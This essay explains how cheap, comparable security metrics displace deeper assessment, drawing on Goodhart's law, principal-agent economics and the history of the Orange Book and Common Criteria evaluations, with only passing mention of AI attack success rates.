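# Why cheap, comparable metrics come to dominate security assurance and AI evaluation

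## What security assurance is, and how a cheap measure displaces a better one

Security assurance is justified confidence that a system will not fail in a specified way, such as a bank's website leaking its customers' records or an AI model helping a stranger write malware. The type of failure must be specified because a product can withstand one kind of attack but not another. Few of the people who need assurance can get it by inspecting the system themselves, so buyers, regulators and the public rely on grades, certificates and scores. In AI, they also rely on figures such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved in a test. These measures differ greatly in how much they cost and how much they reveal. The ones that come to dominate are often cheap and easy to compare, but not necessarily informative.

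Evaluation means collecting evidence for or against an assurance claim. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, writes in "System Evaluation and Assurance", a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), that assurance concerns whether the system will work, while evaluation concerns how to convince other people that it will. Both need a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what means they have and what they want, because a lock that keeps out teenagers may not stop a locksmith. A metric is a number or grade that people use to represent a property they cannot observe directly.

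The relying party is whoever bears the risk if a certificate or score is wrong. Sometimes the relying party runs the evaluation. Anderson describes how burglary insurers have their own laboratories, where an evaluator might spend two weeks or $15,000 looking for flaws in an alarm before the laboratory approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. In a less clear-cut case he describes, a smartcard vendor wants a government certificate so that it can sell the card to a bank, and the bank wants the certificate so that it can push the cost of fraud onto its customers. Nobody consults the customers, although they are the relying party.

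Displacement happens when people base decisions on a cheaper measure instead of a deeper assessment, and shift their money and effort to the cheaper measure too. This starts because security is very hard to see.

### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a short proof of this familiar point. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. Whether a system belongs to Y depends on an open-ended future, so nobody can ever observe that it does. Ten years without a breach could mean that the system is secure or that nobody has found its flaw yet.

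The claim "everything with feature X is safe" is refuted as soon as someone breaks into a system that has X. The claim "everything without feature X is unsafe" could be refuted only by showing that some system without X is safe, and nobody can show that any system is safe. Herley reports having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe, because the theft may come tomorrow. New evidence can therefore add a precaution to the list of requirements but can never remove one, and the list grows until it becomes absurd. A user who followed the advice to keep a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 places of π.

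A more modest claim, that X improves security without being essential, is still hard to test by comparing people who use X with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, a defender of X can give good reasons why it could still help. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have identical voyages until a ship sinks. Attackers adapt, so they may have left a weakness alone only because an easier route was open. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison needs millions of users over several years to show anything. Herley proposes that advocates of X state beforehand under which conditions it should make a visible difference, and that the claim count as refuted if the difference fails to appear.

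Testing is still useful, because Herley mainly criticises claims that a measure is necessary. Any attack on a system could prove false the claim that its defence is enough. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical paper, builds on this by proposing that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attackers tried harder, but even a huge effort can miss most bugs. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, a part-time attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year, and finds 10,000 bugs. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is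 1%. An evaluator with two weeks and a fixed budget would be far less likely to find it.

Better estimates exist, but they take more work. Testers can plant 100 errors in a program and count how many they find. If they find 70 of the planted errors and 70 other bugs, then about 30 real bugs are still undiscovered, assuming the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones. Anderson warns that reality is almost always worse. He also doubts that an organisation that wants to hear its product is free of faults will like the method.

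A much easier way out is to change the question. Herley considers an organisation that writes down a set of security goals and checks systems against them. People can observe whether a system meets the goals, so they no longer have to deal with the awkward set Y. The goals may even be good ones, but an attacker who uses a method they don't cover still gets in, and everyone then remembers that the aim was to avoid the break-in. For instance, a cracking tool can rank passwords by the number of guesses they survive. The ranking is accurate as long as "secure" means "survives guesses", but it doesn't show whether anyone's account is safer. Every security metric involves some substitution of this kind.

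### Cheap, comparable and good for advertising

Three properties make a metric attractive, and people tend not to distinguish them. Low cost matters to whoever pays for the test, comparability matters to the buyer, who has to choose between several products, and usefulness in marketing matters to the vendor.

A measure of security can be cheap, comparable or useful for marketing without being all three. A firm's quick scan of its own code costs almost nothing, but nobody can compare the result with another firm's scan from a different tool. If one skilled team spent a month attacking each of five products, buyers would get an excellent comparison, but the work would be very expensive. The phrase "military-grade encryption" helps sell products but doesn't measure anything. A count of the flaws a vendor fixed last year is cheap to collect and easy to compare with a rival's, but no vendor wants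 to advertise it, since the vendor that looks hardest for flaws may have the highest count and appear the least secure.

A reform that only makes deep assessments cheaper will not displace a letter grade if the result is still a forty-page report that no two readers rank the same way. Even a measure that is both cheap and comparable may not be adopted in the market if vendors have no reason to publish it, though a regulator can require them to.

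Buyers rely on metrics this heavily because they have little else to go on. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, observe that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for better code. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden defects. A signal, in their terms, is a costly act that sets a good seller apart. Security can be worse than the used-car market because the seller of a bad car knows it is bad, whereas a software vendor often does not know how secure its own product is.

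### Why an official who must defend a choice wants a number

Buyers' ignorance explains why they want some outside measure, but not why they so often want a number when they could have an expert's opinion. In his history *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues that quantitative rigour comes from political and social pressure and is not inherent in science. Officials turn to impersonal rules when other people do not trust their judgement.

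In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, leaders of the American accounting profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgement (Porter, 1996, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*). They were probably right about the figures, but they lost because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories. The profession had to create its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

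Engineers faced the same pressure in the history of cost-benefit analysis. Under a 1936 law, the government could authorise a flood-control project only if the US Army Corps of Engineers found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked public dams and canals, challenged the Corps's numbers in detail at the hearings. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight ran for more than a decade. Afterwards uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such fight. Both sides could be held to them, although nobody had shown that they were the most accurate.

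Porter writes about dams and ledgers, so applying his argument to security is an inference. Anderson gives it some support in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, where he writes that managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired when something goes wrong. Corporate lawyers praise this as due diligence. A certificate or a score gives the same protection to a buyer who has never heard of the vendor.

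Numbers also change the work of the people they describe. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that political demands for accountability have outrun what audits can do, and that organisations have responded by reshaping their performance into something auditors can check. The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) describe the result first-hand in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, recalling that measured goals such as efficiency savings pulled them away from teaching, research and the care of students. Both are critics of auditing and they give no count of the hours lost, but their account describes the shift of effort that a theory of displacement has to explain.

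### Displacement in six steps

Taken together, these pressures suggest a sequence:

1. Quality is hidden. Buyers cannot observe how secure a product is, and the vendor may know little more.
2. Buyers need a comparison that they can defend to a superior, a regulator or a court.
3. Buyers or regulators adopt a cheap measure that allows such a comparison.
4. Vendors work towards the measure, or choose who applies it.
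5. Deeper assessment loses money and custom.
6. A failure exposes the gap between the measure and the property, and the response is often another standard measure.

Herley's demand that supporters of a claim say what would count against it applies to this account as much as to password advice. Step 5 is the most likely to be wrong. If a cheap measure spreads while spending on deep assessment holds steady or grows, the measure hasn't displaced deep assessment. If vendors chase a score and their products become harder to attack as a result, step 4 is harmless. The sequence can also stop early, for instance where the relying party pays for the evaluation and has its own money at stake, as with the insurers and burglar alarms. A bad product with a good grade is weak evidence for the account on its own, because deep assessments miss things too. A shift of money and effort away from deep assessment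 would be stronger evidence.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Step 4 rests on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down when somebody uses it "for control purposes". The term now covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. In the paper's model, a regulator has a true goal G, can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. The security examples below are not from the paper, which uses examples about wind speeds and classrooms.

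In the **regressional** case, the proxy is the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so selecting for a high M also selects for luck, even when nobody cheats. Suppose a buyer gives fifty products a short penetration test and picks the top scorer. If luck varies as much from product to product as true quality does, and both follow a normal curve, a product that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. The top scorer is still better on average than a random product, and a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can adjust the score.

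In the **extremal** variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Ordinary companies that install software fixes within a week may well be safer than those that take six months. A company that cuts that time to one hour can't test the fixes first, and may disable its own defences. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, compares the difference between the first two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

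In the **causal** case, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A head of security notices that departments with few open vulnerability tickets have fewer break-ins, and orders staff to close every ticket older than ninety days. The count falls, but the flaws remain. The head of security was right about the correlation, but it didn't show that lowering the count directly would prevent break-ins.

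In the **adversarial** case, somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. A vendor who knows which malware samples a laboratory uses can write detection rules for those samples alone. A bounty for reported bugs can tempt a programmer to plant some and have a friend report them, much as people in colonial India are said, perhaps only in legend, to have bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. Security also has a second adversary, the attacker, who can read a published checklist and learn which weaknesses it gave defenders no reason to fix.

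The four problems often occur together, but they call for different responses. Discounting high scores corrects for luck but not for a vendor who has seen the test. Keeping test samples secret hinders that vendor, but it doesn't help when the relationship between score and security fails at the extremes.

Pursuing a measure hard can be merely wasteful, or it can do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case weak and the second strong, and prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough (a long tail), optimising the measure can work against the goal. Security scores plausibly belong in that group, since one flaw outside the test can give an attacker control of the whole system, but this is a guess about how the errors are distributed,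 not a measurement.

### When measured and unmeasured work compete

Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure. Economists study what happens to the unmeasured work with a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) for several tasks and can measure some of them much better than others. The paper's leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach whatever the test covered instead of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

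The starkest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The builder divides attention between things the owner cannot measure, such as care over detail (t₁), and something measurable, such as finishing on time (t₂). The job has no value to the owner if t₁ is zero. The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Under a fixed wage, the builder works until further work becomes unpleasant and is content to split the hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour on t₂ pays more than an hour on t₁, so t₁ drops to zero and the job becomes worthless to the owner. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

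With less extreme assumptions the best rate of reward for the measured task (task 1, where task 2 cannot be measured) is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe how the burden of effort rises. If effort on one task makes the other more burdensome, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, and it can even turn negative. If it makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should grow. Security work includes both cases. Hours spent taking screenshots for an auditor can't be spent on other security work, but an accurate inventory of every program a company runs is easy to check and also helps the people who look for deeper flaws.

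An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A vendor has 100 engineer-days and spends a days on controls that an assessor checks and b days on work that nobody checks, such as a search for design errors. True security is 10√a + 20√b, so both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and unchecked work adds twice as much security as checked work for the same number of days. The published score is √a.

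| Days on checked controls (a) | Days on unchecked work (b) | Score | True security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 224 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 212 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 179 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 119 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 |

The best split for security is 20 and 80. If sales depend on the score alone, the vendor chooses 100 and 0. The score then more than doubles and security falls by more than half, but a buyer who follows the published score sees only improvement.

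In the table, moving the first thirty days into checked work reduces true security by about 5%, while moving the last day lowers it by 19.5 points and raises the score by only 0.05. Moderate pressure to raise the score therefore does modest harm in this example. Most of the damage comes when a vendor cares only about the score, so a vendor with even a little reason to care about unchecked work, such as a demanding customer or fear of a public failure, ends up far from the bottom row.

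Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A vendor could do this by not making the engineers who hunt for design flaws responsible for the score. But in the model, the employer designs the jobs and sets the pay. A relying party, such as a company that buys software, controls neither and cannot offer the vendor a fixed wage in place of sales, so it cannot follow some of the model's best advice.

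### The case for cheap measures

For most systems, buyers don't have the option of ignoring scores and paying for experts. At the $15,000 that Anderson mentions for a burglar alarm, examining a thousand products once would cost $15 million. An automated check can cover all of them and run again after the vendors change their code, whereas a deep assessment describes only the version that the assessors saw. If a product changes every fortnight, a shallow test of the current version may be more useful than a thorough test of last year's.

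Rules also limit favouritism. Porter imagines tax authorities dropping their endless regulations and letting wise experts decide what each citizen owed. He grants that the experts might conceivably do better than the rules, but argues that decisions would vary from place to place and people would soon suspect abuse of power. A small vendor with a good product and no friends in government has the same reason to prefer a published test to a committee's opinion. Even simple rules can be useful. Anderson is scathing about many evaluation schemes in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, but still finds long lists of threats valuable to an engineer, because it is very easy to forget one in the mass of detail. Power has softened his position, arguing in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it.

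The strongest argument for a cheap measure is that it can improve the security of vendors who would otherwise do almost nothing. The invented vendor above would have spent 100 days on security with or without a score. A vendor that would have spent only ten days, split in the best way, has a true security of about 71. If it instead spends 100 days because customers care about the score, all of them on checked controls, its true security rises to 100. With these numbers, the break-even point is 20 days. Chasing the same score makes a vendor safer if it would otherwise have spent less time than that, and less safe if it would have spent more and split the time well.

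## Government evaluators and the Orange Book, 1970 to 1998

In the 1960s computers began to serve several people at once, through terminals in different rooms or buildings. Until then the US military had run classified jobs one at a time on machines in locked vaults. Now it had to trust software to stop a user with a low clearance from reading someone else's secrets. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it also used for a classified aircraft project, and that the Department of Defense realised it had no policy for such a case. In October 1967 the department's science board set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute.

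The task force finished the Ware Report in February 1970 and concluded that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a system open to people without clearance. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) quotes extensively from the report's provisions for evaluating systems. Technical experts would inspect and test a system on behalf of the "Responsible Authority", the head of the department or agency that had to ensure the system operated properly. This authority would decide how long and thorough the tests should be, so the official who would answer for a leak would also control the evaluation, much like the insurers who test burglar alarms. The task force offered no scoring rule and wrote that, for the time being, a team of programmers, hardware and communications specialists and security experts had to use its best judgement on each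 system.

Ware's group wanted three certifications:

- **Design certification** establishes that the safeguards in a system's hardware and software work as intended and are together good enough to protect classified information. Once a design has passed, each copy needs only a check that the safeguards are present and working.
- **Installation certification** examines one particular site. It covers the installed equipment, the communication links, the operating procedures, the physical safeguards and the way the organisation in charge runs the system.
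- **Recertification** repeats some of this work periodically, as circumstances require.

A well-designed system can still fail if all the operators at a site share one password or if someone later changes the software. But a vendor can sell only the design certificate with the product, because certifying the site and rechecking the system after changes depend on the customer. Murdoch and his co-authors classify the later American criteria, and the schemes that followed them, as design certification only. The military kept checking sites, and Lipner (2015) notes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that its rules for approving a system for operation still resembled Ware's proposals in 2014. But site approval had become separate from product rating, and only the rating appeared on a public list.

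### From expert judgement to a ladder of levels

A second panel, led in 1972 by the consultant James P. Anderson, reported that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time. It estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It recommended concentrating security in a small core that checks every access to data and is simple enough for people to analyse completely.

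The government first paid research contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed instead for ordinary computer companies to build secure products for general sale and for the government to evaluate them. *New vistas on info-system security* dates the bargain to late 1980. Industry would invest its own resources, and in return the government would do the testing. From 1981 the evaluators were based at the National Security Agency (NSA), in what became the National Computer Security Center. In August 1983 the center published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book.

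The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), an appendix to a book on computer security, summarises the classes:

| Class | What it required |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can keep others from accidentally reading or destroying their files |
| C2 | Individual logins and audit records, so that each user is accountable |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, and access rules that users cannot override |
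| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, a structured design, and attention to covert channels (hidden routes by which one program can leak data to another) |
| B3 | A tamperproof core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical analysis of the design |

A higher rating can add security functions, better evidence that the functions work, or both. Moving from C2 to B1 mostly adds a function, the labels. The step from B3 to A1 adds only better evidence that the existing functions work.

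Even at A1, the proof covered only the design, not the program customers ran. Early drafts had a class A2, which would have extended proof to the source code, but specialists on one project to prove code got through only two to six lines per working day. The security core that Digital Equipment built for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. At that rate, counting each statement as a line, one person would have needed 33 to 100 years to prove the core. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work.

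The ladder suited purchasing much better than Ware's case-by-case judgement did. A tender can ask for "B2 or higher", and anyone can check a bid against the list. A team's report on one computer centre doesn't help a different agency rank rival products. The Department of Defense included specifying security requirements for acquisitions in the book's stated scope. Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewer that the classes gave the average programme manager a very valuable "shorthand", since the manager had no idea what went into a B2 system but knew what to do with one. He was describing the second step in the account of displacement, in which officials need a comparison they can defend.

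### What an evaluation involved

According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor first had to find a government sponsor for its product. It then gave the product and its documents to a team of engineers from the center and from government-funded research institutes, who compared them with the requirements of the class. The team asked for explanations, further documents and sometimes changes before deciding whether the product met the requirements. This process often took two to three years.

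The evaluators could find real differences between products. A 1982 draft of the Orange Book listed IBM's RACF, an add-on that controls access to mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's failure to ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included it and received a C2 rating.

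Other disputes were harder to justify. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but others applied the book, and the final version left out the draft's examples. Vendors and evaluators argued over terms such as "named objects" in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. In 1988 one evaluator said that "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". That is close to the expert discretion Ware had wanted, but the vendors had expected a published standard.

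By the mid-1980s the evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book asked for little at those levels. They reasonably argued that they couldn't evaluate a system they didn't understand. Vendors responded by hiring people to write documents for the evaluators, which the vendors' own developers did not use. This is the fourth step, work directed at the measure, and it happened even though the evaluators were government experts whom no vendor had chosen or paid. The National Research Council pointed out that the criteria also gave vendors no reward for protection beyond what a class required.

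*Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the same 1991 National Academies book, describes how slow evaluation was. By 1990 the center was completing about five evaluations a year, often with staff who had little experience of complex systems. One staff member told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, and evaluation tended to start late, so the rating often arrived after newer technology had superseded the product. The software company Sybase began work on a secure database in 1985 and released it in February 1990. The Air Force adopted it for managing airlifts, but the center was still revising the criteria for databases and would not give an opinion for many months. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received the highest rating, A1, in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

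### What buyers paid for

Lipner's year-by-year table lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998:

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

The table counts new versions of a product separately, so the number of distinct products is lower. The center had expected vendors to pass quickly through C2, use B1 as what its staff called "training wheels", and then build the B2 to A1 systems it really wanted. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at those upper levels, and several of those were for new versions of products already counted.

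Few customers paid for the upper levels. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so Honeywell aimed for B3. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded. Digital Equipment started planning its VAX security core in 1981, had a working prototype by 1984 and cancelled the product in 1990, after most customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, so his history is partly a participant's account, though MacKenzie and Pottinger reached similar conclusions about the market from interviews with others.

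Government buyers were not much keener on rated products. Of 30 government tenders from 1989 that the National Academies' committee examined, 13 required compliance with official security standards and five had no security requirements. Three military tenders named no Orange Book class. An Air Force office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. Someone who had worked on SCOMP recalled tenders that implied strong security requirements, which were then waived or weakened. Agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available and compatible with their existing equipment.

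The government responded by requiring less. A July 1987 directive gave federal agencies and their contractors until 1992 to put C2 controls on multiuser systems that held classified or sensitive information, and the center promoted it as "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy worked, and the National Academies report that many people credited it with stimulating C2 products. The totals in Lipner's table fit that view only loosely. The center completed 10 evaluations in the four years to 1987, 20 in the next five years, and 46 in the six years after the deadline, 17 of them in 1994. A queue of two to three years explains some of the lag. B1 evaluations also increased, although the policy did not require them.

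C2 probably did some good. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, and its features, such as individual logins and audit records, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. But the rating could cover much less than a buyer might think. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled. The installation certificate Ware proposed would have had to account for any network connection.

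It is hard to tell whether the upper classes failed because buyers rejected deep assessment, since the Orange Book tied assessment to specific security features. A customer who wanted strong evidence also had to take the labels and mandatory rules. These were of no use to banks and other companies, which worried more about someone altering their data than reading it. Even for the military, a message system built on the official security model was almost unusable in an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory. Products at B3 and above also needed case-by-case export approval. The government granted every application over three years, about 15 a year, but the delay and uncertainty still put vendors off. Nobody offered buyers a thoroughly examined product with ordinary functions, so their refusal to buy a B3 system doesn't show what they would have paid for the examination alone.

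### Europe hands the work to commercial laboratories

European governments tried to separate a product's security features from the confidence that they worked. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria in May 1990, followed in June 1991 by a version for operational use, *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, or ITSEC. The vendor stated what its product was supposed to protect, and levels from E0 to E6 expressed only how much confidence the evaluation gave that it did so. A simple device with no labels could now earn a high level. But products became harder to compare, because two at the same level might have been tested for different things. Walker disliked this trend when it appeared in American drafts, and predicted that people would pick and choose and "get hurt real bad".

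ITSEC also moved the lower levels of evaluation to commercial laboratories, which the vendor paid and the government regulated, while government laboratories kept the highest levels. Officials wanted to extend evaluation from defence to many other uses, and hoped this would produce more evaluated products at lower cost. Anderson and Fuloria give these reasons in discussing the Common Criteria, the international scheme that later adopted this structure, but they give no prices. National interest mattered too, because the American center accepted only American vendors and other countries responded by setting up their own schemes. The arrangement removed the queue for a few government engineers, but it also let vendors choose their evaluator, which later gave them a reason to look for a lenient one.

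Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic now had to have their products evaluated twice. Talks on a common scheme began in the early 1990s. The first version of the Common Criteria appeared in January 1996 and the second in May 1998. The American programme then told vendors in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that no new evaluations against the Orange Book could start.

### Slowness, price and weak demand

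Government evaluation ended more because it was slow than because commercial laboratories were cheap. Agencies were already buying unrated products in the 1980s, before ITSEC existed, and vendors saw no detectable loss of sales from lacking a rating. The cheap alternative then was to skip evaluation. Commercial laboratories mattered later, when governments had to decide who would replace the center's engineers.

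Weak demand for what the upper classes contained seems to have mattered at least as much as delay. SCOMP had its A1 rating by 1985 and still hardly sold, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. More evaluators might have shortened the wait, but they would not have made military labels useful to a bank. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a cycle in which long development and evaluation made secure products expensive and outdated, so few people bought them, and small sales raised the price of each copy further.

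The six-step account therefore fits this period only in part. Quality was hidden, officials wanted a comparison they could defend, and vendors worked towards the criteria. The third step, in which a cheap measure is adopted, is doubtful, because Orange Book classes were easy to compare but expensive to obtain. Even C2 was cheap only compared with the classes above it. Deep assessment lost customers after 1990, when vendors stopped starting new products at B2 or above, but it had never had many. Nor did a public failure force the change. According to Lipner, clear evidence that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others came in the late 1990s, when governments had already been negotiating the replacement for years.

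## The Common Criteria and laboratories paid by the vendor, 1999 to 2026

The Common Criteria became an international standard in 1999 and replaced the Orange Book. As under Europe's ITSEC, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, which *System Evaluation and Assurance* calls a "pernicious innovation". More than thirty countries now recognise the certificates. Certified products include firewalls, operating systems, smartcards, and systems that identify rubbish bins so that households can be charged by how full their bins are.

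An evaluation starts with the security target, a document the vendor writes. It defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product the laboratory will examine, and lists the security functions the vendor claims for that part. The vendor can also claim that the product conforms to a protection profile, which sets out the threats and requirements for a whole class of products. In theory customers write the profiles, but governments, trade associations and vendors have written them too.

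The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, tests the product and writes a confidential report. A government body reviews it, publishes a summary and issues the certificate. In the United States that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST founded in 1997. Since July 2002, with some exceptions, American agencies have had to buy evaluated products for systems that handle classified or intelligence work, so a vendor without a certificate can lose these sales.

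Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) grade the depth of the examination from EAL1 to EAL7. The table is based on *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| Level | What the examination involves |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance |
| EAL2 | Also some design information and test results from the vendor |
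| EAL3 | Repeats of selected vendor tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL5 | A partly formal design, and resistance to attackers of moderate ability |
| EAL6 | Partly formal verification of the design, and resistance to highly able attackers |
| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results |

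A higher level means a deeper examination, but not necessarily a more secure product. As under ITSEC, laboratories may have tested two products at the same level for different things. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, studied a version of Windows that had reached EAL4. Its evaluation assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users, as Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) note in *sec-certs*. Two of the vendors that GAO visited had used a profile that covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. A buyer has to read both security targets to compare two such products, but can simply require EAL4 in a tender.

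The certificate also applies only to one version of the product in one configuration, so it no longer covers the product if an administrator sets it up differently from the laboratory. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) draws on his time as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory to point out that a vendor can get a product certified without anyone examining its most-used features.

### When the evaluation leaves out the part that matters

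Anderson and Fuloria complain that many vendors obtained certificates for unrealistically stripped-down configurations. One of their examples is Windows NT, which evaluators examined as a workstation without a disk, useful for little except as a terminal to a server. But *System Evaluation and Assurance* ties this restriction to NT's Orange Book rating, and government engineers did that evaluation without payment from Microsoft. Payment by the vendor therefore can't be the only reason for narrow evaluations, and a small configuration is also much easier to examine.

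A clearer case is FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment that also relies on commercial laboratories. The highest of its four levels, level 4, implies that nobody knows a way to extract the secret keys from the equipment. The first device to reach level 4 was the IBM 4758, a card that banks plug into a computer to store and use their keys. It had several layers of tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays. Researchers at Cambridge, including Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, extracted keys without tampering with the hardware, by using IBM's banking software, which the evaluators had not examined.

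Most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate left out the software that enforced the rules banks cared about, though the evaluators may well have done excellent work on the hardware. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Ware Report warned in 1970 against combining certified and uncertified parts.

The evaluation of card terminals, which shops use to read customers' bank cards and PINs, was itself poor. Under the banking industry's protection profile, tampering with a single terminal should have cost at least $25,000. Cambridge researchers tested the two most common models and found them trivial to tamper with. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on one model that sounded certified, the Ingenico i3300.

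Vendors advertised such terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated them, but no government body had reviewed its work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade association, called the terminals "evaluated" and kept both the report and the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the Common Criteria in the UK, disclaimed responsibility. This case is weak evidence against the full scheme, since the official review never took place. But vendors could sell terminals on the word "evaluated" alone, and the people who relied on it included customers whom banks accused of carelessness or even fraud when they disputed a payment.

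### Competition between laboratories

Vendors could now look for a laboratory that asked fewer questions, charged less or finished sooner. Economists have since studied this kind of choice, but the evidence about the Common Criteria comes mostly from individual disputes. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business as a result.

In the late 1990s, European governments argued over the digital tachograph, a device that records how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. France made a proposal that favoured French suppliers, but Britain and Germany considered it insecure. The French side wrote a relaxed protection profile and sent it to a British laboratory for evaluation. The laboratory, an army software company, approved the profile even though it knew nothing about smartcards, on which the tachograph depended. It also did not know that the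 British government opposed the profile. Britain then had to either accept the weaker standard or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted the standard.

Evaluators can also face pressure from intelligence agencies. The British health service once tried out two encryption products, a £3,000 Danish one and a £100,000 one from a British defence contractor. GCHQ wanted the British product because it gave the authorities a way to obtain the keys. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the Danish software worked and the British software was unusable, but a company with an evaluation licence reported the reverse. Anderson suspects that its staff wrote what they knew GCHQ wanted to read. A laboratory that depends on vendors for fees and on an intelligence agency for its licence has reason to please both, even though the risk may fall on someone else.

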